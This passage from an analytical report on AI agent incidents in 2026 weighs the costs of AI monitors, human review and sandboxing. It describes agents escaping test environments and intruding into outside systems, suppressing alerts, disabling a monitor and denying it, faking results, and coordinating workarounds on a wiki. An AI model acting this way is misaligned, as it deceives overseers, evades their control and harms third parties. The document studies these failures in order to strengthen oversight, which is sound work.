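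| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Tested sandbox, general security monitoring, on-call staff; reasoning monitors not running | The sandbox, and the handling of earlier warnings | Hugging Face with AI triage, then OpenAI's security monitoring | About two days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI |
| AISI, July | Sandbox with internet access, general security monitoring | Nothing limited or watched what agents did online | AISI's security monitoring; a maintainer separately refused the malicious code | Up to three days, then one hour to stop the runs |
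| Anthropic and Irregular, from April | Environment believed to be sealed, review of sampled transcripts | The environment was open to the internet | Anthropic, in a special review | At least 85 days for the earliest case |
| OpenAI, October 3 | AI monitor with alerts | An agent suppressed the alerts | OpenAI | Same day |
| OpenAI, October 6 | AI monitor, and a warning not to disable it | An agent left the monitor out and denied it | OpenAI | Same day |

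In none of these incidents did a monitor built to watch agents read the harmful actions and judge them harmless. In the summer incidents, no such monitor was watching the whole evaluation. In October, agents interfered with the monitoring. Containment failed outright at OpenAI and Irregular, and AISI had left it open on purpose. These incidents are therefore stronger evidence against sandboxes than against monitors.

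The record is biased in favor of monitors, though, because evasion that nobody notices never gets reported. The incidents are good evidence that containment fails, but much weaker evidence that monitors succeed.

Closer monitoring seems to have led to faster detection. OpenAI found both October cases on the same day, in coding work that its AI monitors cover almost completely. General security monitoring took days, and at Anthropic, where automated reviews mostly covered a sample, the first case went unnoticed for months. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* also reports that an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorized access to an Australian health portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered it on August 11, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. This is only a rough pattern, because the cases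 are few and the tasks very different, but it agrees with the theory that a boundary needs something to detect when it has failed.

Human review had mixed results. The maintainer stopped an attack that no technical barrier would have prevented. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue even though they had a correct alert and had traced it to its source. The maintainer had a clear decision to make about one piece of code, while the on-call staff had to decide whether to interrupt their colleagues' work over behavior that nobody had seen before, and no rule required them to stop it. In OpenAI's case, a rule that made stopping the default might have helped more than better reviewers, and the company has now adopted one for its most severe alerts.

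All three organizations responded by strengthening both containment and monitoring, which considerably delayed their research. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Cases that reached the public

The table's five rows are too few to give a rate, and the available rates vary widely. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (about one in 12) and broke into real systems in six of Anthropic's 141,006 (about one in 23,500). The two organizations counted different things, and AISI's agents had internet access by design. Such figures may depend more on an agent's tasks and environment than on its inclination to cause harm.

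The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the summer's cases weren't isolated, but nobody knows how many more went undocumented.

Most of the agents in the summer incidents were also running with reduced safeguards. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterward, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its own cases. These claims are reasonable, though both companies have products to defend. The October cases are harder to dismiss as the result of reduced safeguards because,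 as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* points out, the models involved were already available to the public.

Companies also have considerable control over which incidents become known. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the incident.

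The wiki's moderators had noticed the posts by June and begun deleting them. Fortune (2026) reports that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others, and that the activity ended abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. If they're right, OpenAI knew agents were communicating through an outside website well before it told anyone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's explanation is that there isn't yet a clear standard for reporting this kind of misaligned behavior.

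Public incidents probably overrepresent harm to outsiders, because companies may find it easier to keep quiet about harm that stays inside their own systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, and outsiders made the wiki episode public. This bias would make failures of containment look more common, relative to failures of monitoring or review, than they are.

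Finally, most of these agents wanted a better score on a test. They hid from the scorer because it could deny them the reward, and many of them described their plans freely in reasoning that people could read later. An agent that wanted to hide from its overseers would have had good reason to write less. Only the October cases might be different. Those agents had no obvious reward to gain from being unobserved. OpenAI doesn't know whether they failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. It plans to find out by running paired evaluations, replaying the agents' decisions from the same starting point, and examining the models' internal activity.

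## What each safeguard costs

The third step of the argument from evasion is advice about where to put effort, so it depends on what the same effort achieves with each safeguard. Five kinds of cost matter, and their form varies by safeguard.

| Cost | AI monitor | Human review | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Writing and testing its rules, connecting it to every place agents run | Hiring and training people, giving them ways to check the work | Isolated environments, narrow credentials, stand-ins for outside services |
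| Running | Computation for each action | Staff hours for each action | Upkeep whenever the work or the software changes |
| Delay | Seconds for a check that blocks, longer for a later review | Minutes or hours, depending on who is free | Little for each action, more for each new task |
| False alarms | A retry or an interruption | Good work sent back | Legitimate work blocked |
| Lost usefulness | Usually small | The agent works at a person's pace | Anything the limits rule out |

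Companies publish more about the cost of running safeguards than about any other cost, and very little about the cost of building them. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "substantial engineering work" on its research environments but gives no amount.

### Reading a million actions

In the running example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action, reading them all takes about 8,300 hours a day, or more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts. (The earlier figure of 5,000 reviewers assumed careful reading, at 2.4 minutes per action.) If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the 30-second review costs about $833,000 a day, or $304 million a year.

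Suppose each monitor check uses 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at an average price of $1 per million tokens. Each check would cost a fifth of a cent, and a million checks a day would cost $2,000.

That price is an assumption, but published figures suggest it's reasonable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna can answer a hard science question for $0.0004. A million judgments at that price would cost $400. The website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.2, a frontier model in early 2026, at $14 per million output tokens. If every token cost that much, the monitor would cost $28,000 a day. The token count is less certain, because a monitor that rereads a long session before each decision could use many times more than 2,000.

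OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it monitors, though this varies a lot between training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at public prices. If the 20% applied to that work, monitoring would cost about $120 per researcher per day. For the same amount, a human reviewer paid $100 an hour could work for 72 minutes, enough to read 144 actions at 30 seconds each.

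### How much evasion changes the ranking

The next table shows each arrangement's daily cost divided by the number of harmful actions it catches. The figures depend on two assumptions that favor human review: people recognize harm whenever they read it, and an agent's evasion works only on the monitor.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Cost per catch if the monitor catches 90% | If it catches 45% | If it catches 9% |
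|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone, blocking what it flags | $2,000 | $222 | $444 | $2,222 |
| Monitor plus 20 reviewers who read its alerts | $18,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| People read everything for 30 seconds | $833,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 |
| 20 reviewers read at random, carefully | $16,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Triage would still cost less per catch than reading everything if the monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 9%. The rate would have to fall to about 2% for the two to cost the same per catch. Even if the monitor cost $28,000 a day and had a catch rate of 9%, triage would cost about $49,000 per catch.

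If human reviewers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, reading everything would cost about $610,000 for each one caught. Triage would also cost more, because the same reviewers judge its alerts.

But a low cost per catch doesn't mean that the company is safe. With a catch rate of 9%, triage still lets through about nine harmful actions a day. So the company also needs to know the cost of each additional catch if it switched from triage to reading everything. The switch costs about $815,000 a day and yields one more catch if the monitor catches 90%, or 9.1 more, at about $90,000 each, if evasion has cut the catch rate to 9%.

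The argument from evasion is therefore right that human review is worth more when a monitor does worse. In this example, though, having people read everything would still make sense only if the company expected to lose about $90,000 or more from each missed action.

### False alarms and waiting

The monitor in the example also flags about 4,000 harmless actions a day. Their cost depends almost entirely on who deals with them. According to Anthropic, a false alarm in Claude Code's auto mode usually leads to one retry. If a retry uses ten cents of computation, 4,000 of them cost $400. If each false alarm instead interrupts a developer for five minutes, the total is about $33,000, far more than the cost of the monitor.

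This explains why Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Its fast first stage alone would flag 85,000 harmless actions in a million. Reading those carefully would take 425 reviewers instead of 20 and cost an extra $324,000 a day. The company would catch about one more harmful action in ten, based on Anthropic's figures for overeager behavior.

Using two stages also saves computation. If written reasoning takes 20 times as much computation as the yes-or-no filter, and the filter passes on 8.5% of actions, the average check takes 2.7 times as much as the filter alone, compared with 20 times if every action went straight to written reasoning. The second stage can also reuse nearly all of the input the first has already processed.

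Monitors that read an agent's reasoning have a less visible cost. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that these monitors can be far more effective than ones that read only a model's actions and output. But a developer may have to accept a "monitorability tax" to keep the reasoning informative, for instance by running a smaller model that must think longer to match a larger one.

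The main drawback of human review is delay. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has research agents that work overnight in auto mode and return finished code changes by morning. If every command needed approval, an agent would stop at its first request and wait until someone was awake to approve it.

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. Those users chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive or keener on agents. A count of changes also doesn't measure their value, and somebody has to review the extra code. The true effect could be much smaller and still matter, since a 2.5% gain would be worth $20 a day for an engineer who costs $100 an hour.

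The share of sessions that include a blocked action can't show that a classifier stops dangerous actions without slowing legitimate tasks, because false alarms alone could account for it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 25 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous. Anthropic reports a share of about 10% at the payroll company Gusto and takes it as evidence that the classifier is stopping dangerous actions without slowing legitimate tasks.

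### What isolation takes away

A sandbox adds little overhead to each action. Its main drawbacks are that it blocks some of the agent's work and has to be updated as the agent's tasks change. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Containment is therefore much less of a burden for an agent that repeats one narrow job than for one whose tasks change every week.

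Containment would disrupt frontier AI research more than most other work. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September about frequent comments on their posts telling the company to just unplug its models. The engineer explained that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

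OpenAI found a less drastic way to keep its frontier models off the live internet during training. It built what it calls an offline world, a large indexed collection of saved web pages where models can practice browsing and using applications. The company says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. If so, OpenAI avoids much of the loss in usefulness, but has to pay to build the collection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from customers' use of its products, where some agents, such as one that books flights, need live websites.

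The boundary also needed repairs almost at once. On September 20 a model got out of the offline world through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused frontier training until October 1. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for weaknesses. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found several previously unknown flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power to keep testing the boundary, so testing is an ongoing cost.

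Some of the upkeep is outside the operator's control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. An operator who installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

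Monitoring needs upkeep as well. The same report says METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weakness, though the two organizations haven't verified the fix.

### Paying after a failure

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also paused training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and reports significant cost and delays to its research.

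The only dollar estimate covers a small part of the incident's cost. Outside experts put the computation used to investigate it at $4 million to $15 million, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computation, the same sum would pay to monitor $20 million to $75 million worth of computation. The estimate leaves out staff time, delayed models and legal trouble, including an investigation by Alabama's attorney general. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents that it found in a broader review.

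OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, so not all of the delay should be attributed to the Hugging Face incident. Its upcoming Astra models seemed to have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. As Karliner admits in the SC Media commentary, nobody knows what prevention would have cost. Karliner still sensibly concludes that companies should count security as part of the cost of deploying an agent, instead of adding it after a failure.

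### Cheaper models, steady wages

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches that score, to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that part of the decline may come from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money.

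Engineers' time hasn't become cheaper in the same way. If the monitor's price fell 13-fold in a year and wages stayed the same, the monitor would cost $154 a day instead of $2,000. Triage would still cost $16,154 a day, only 10% less than the original $18,000, because nearly all of the money goes to reviewers.

The best use of cheaper models may therefore be a monitor that raises fewer false alarms. Halving the false alarms would save the company about $8,000 a day in reviewers' time, so it could spend five times as much on the monitor and break even. But it would save most of that money only if it employed fewer reviewers. Given how much people miss, it might be better to keep all 20 and let them spend twice as long on each alert.

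Two things limit these savings. First, the 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of capability, and a company whose agents improve every few months can't keep last year's monitor. If it always buys a monitor nearly as capable as its agents, the overhead may stay near OpenAI's 20% no matter how far prices fall. Second, agents get cheaper too, so companies will probably run more of them. If the same budget paid for 13 million actions a day, 20 careful reviewers could read 0.03% of them instead of 0.4%.

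### When an expensive check is worth it

A review is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, *L* is the loss that action would cause, and *C* is the cost of the review, including any delay. The table shows how large the loss must be to justify a review if the reviewer stops every harmful action and delay costs nothing. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful actions, the figures in the last column double.

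| What a person reviews | Cost of the review | Chance of harm | Loss at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action, for 30 seconds | $0.83 | 1 in 100,000 | $83,000 |
| An alert from the monitor, for 2.4 minutes | $4 | About 1 in 445 | $1,800 |
| An action that can affect production systems or customers' money, for 2.4 minutes | $4 | 1 in 1,000 | $4,000 |
| A major change to a production system, for four hours | $400 | 1 in 1,000 | $400,000 |

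The third row assumes, as before, that narrow permissions confine all ten harmful actions to a pool of 10,000 actions. Fifty people could read all of these carefully for $40,000 a day. Triage would still be much cheaper, since the monitor would raise only about 50 alerts a day. But if evasion cut the monitor's catch rate to 9%, reading everything in the pool would find 9.1 more harmful actions a day than triage, at about $4,400 each. Without narrow permissions, even a 30-second look at every action costs about $90,000 per additional catch. Someone who wants more human review should therefore start by narrowing what agents can do.

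The same reasoning applies to strict isolation. Suppose an agent does $5,000 worth of work a day, and cutting it off from the internet would prevent a fifth of that work. Isolation then costs $1,000 a day plus upkeep. If it lowers the daily chance of a $20 million loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it saves $1,800 a day on average and is worth having if upkeep costs less than $800 a day. If the worst likely loss is $200,000, the same reduction in risk saves only $18 a day, and the company should leave the agent connected.

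Strategic evasion makes *p* and *r* very hard to estimate, because the agent chooses when to act. The size of the loss is easier to judge, since it depends largely on what the agent's permissions allow and whether anyone can undo the damage. So the company should reserve its slowest and most expensive checks for actions that could do great and permanent harm, even if they don't look suspicious. It should also make more actions reversible where it can. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup out of the agent's reach, the deletion would have done far less damage, whichever safeguard had failed.

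The average cost of a risk is a poor guide when a company couldn't survive the loss. A 1 in 10,000 daily chance of losing $20 million costs $2,000 a day on average, which a large company can treat as an expense. A single loss might bankrupt a small company, so the small company has good reason to pay more than $2,000 a day to avoid the risk.

A company's accounts also leave out harm to others. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion by agents it hadn't chosen to run, and the cost to Hugging Face wouldn't appear in OpenAI's budget unless OpenAI had to pay compensation. If developers weigh only their own losses, they will spend too little on every safeguard, and probably least on those that protect outsiders.
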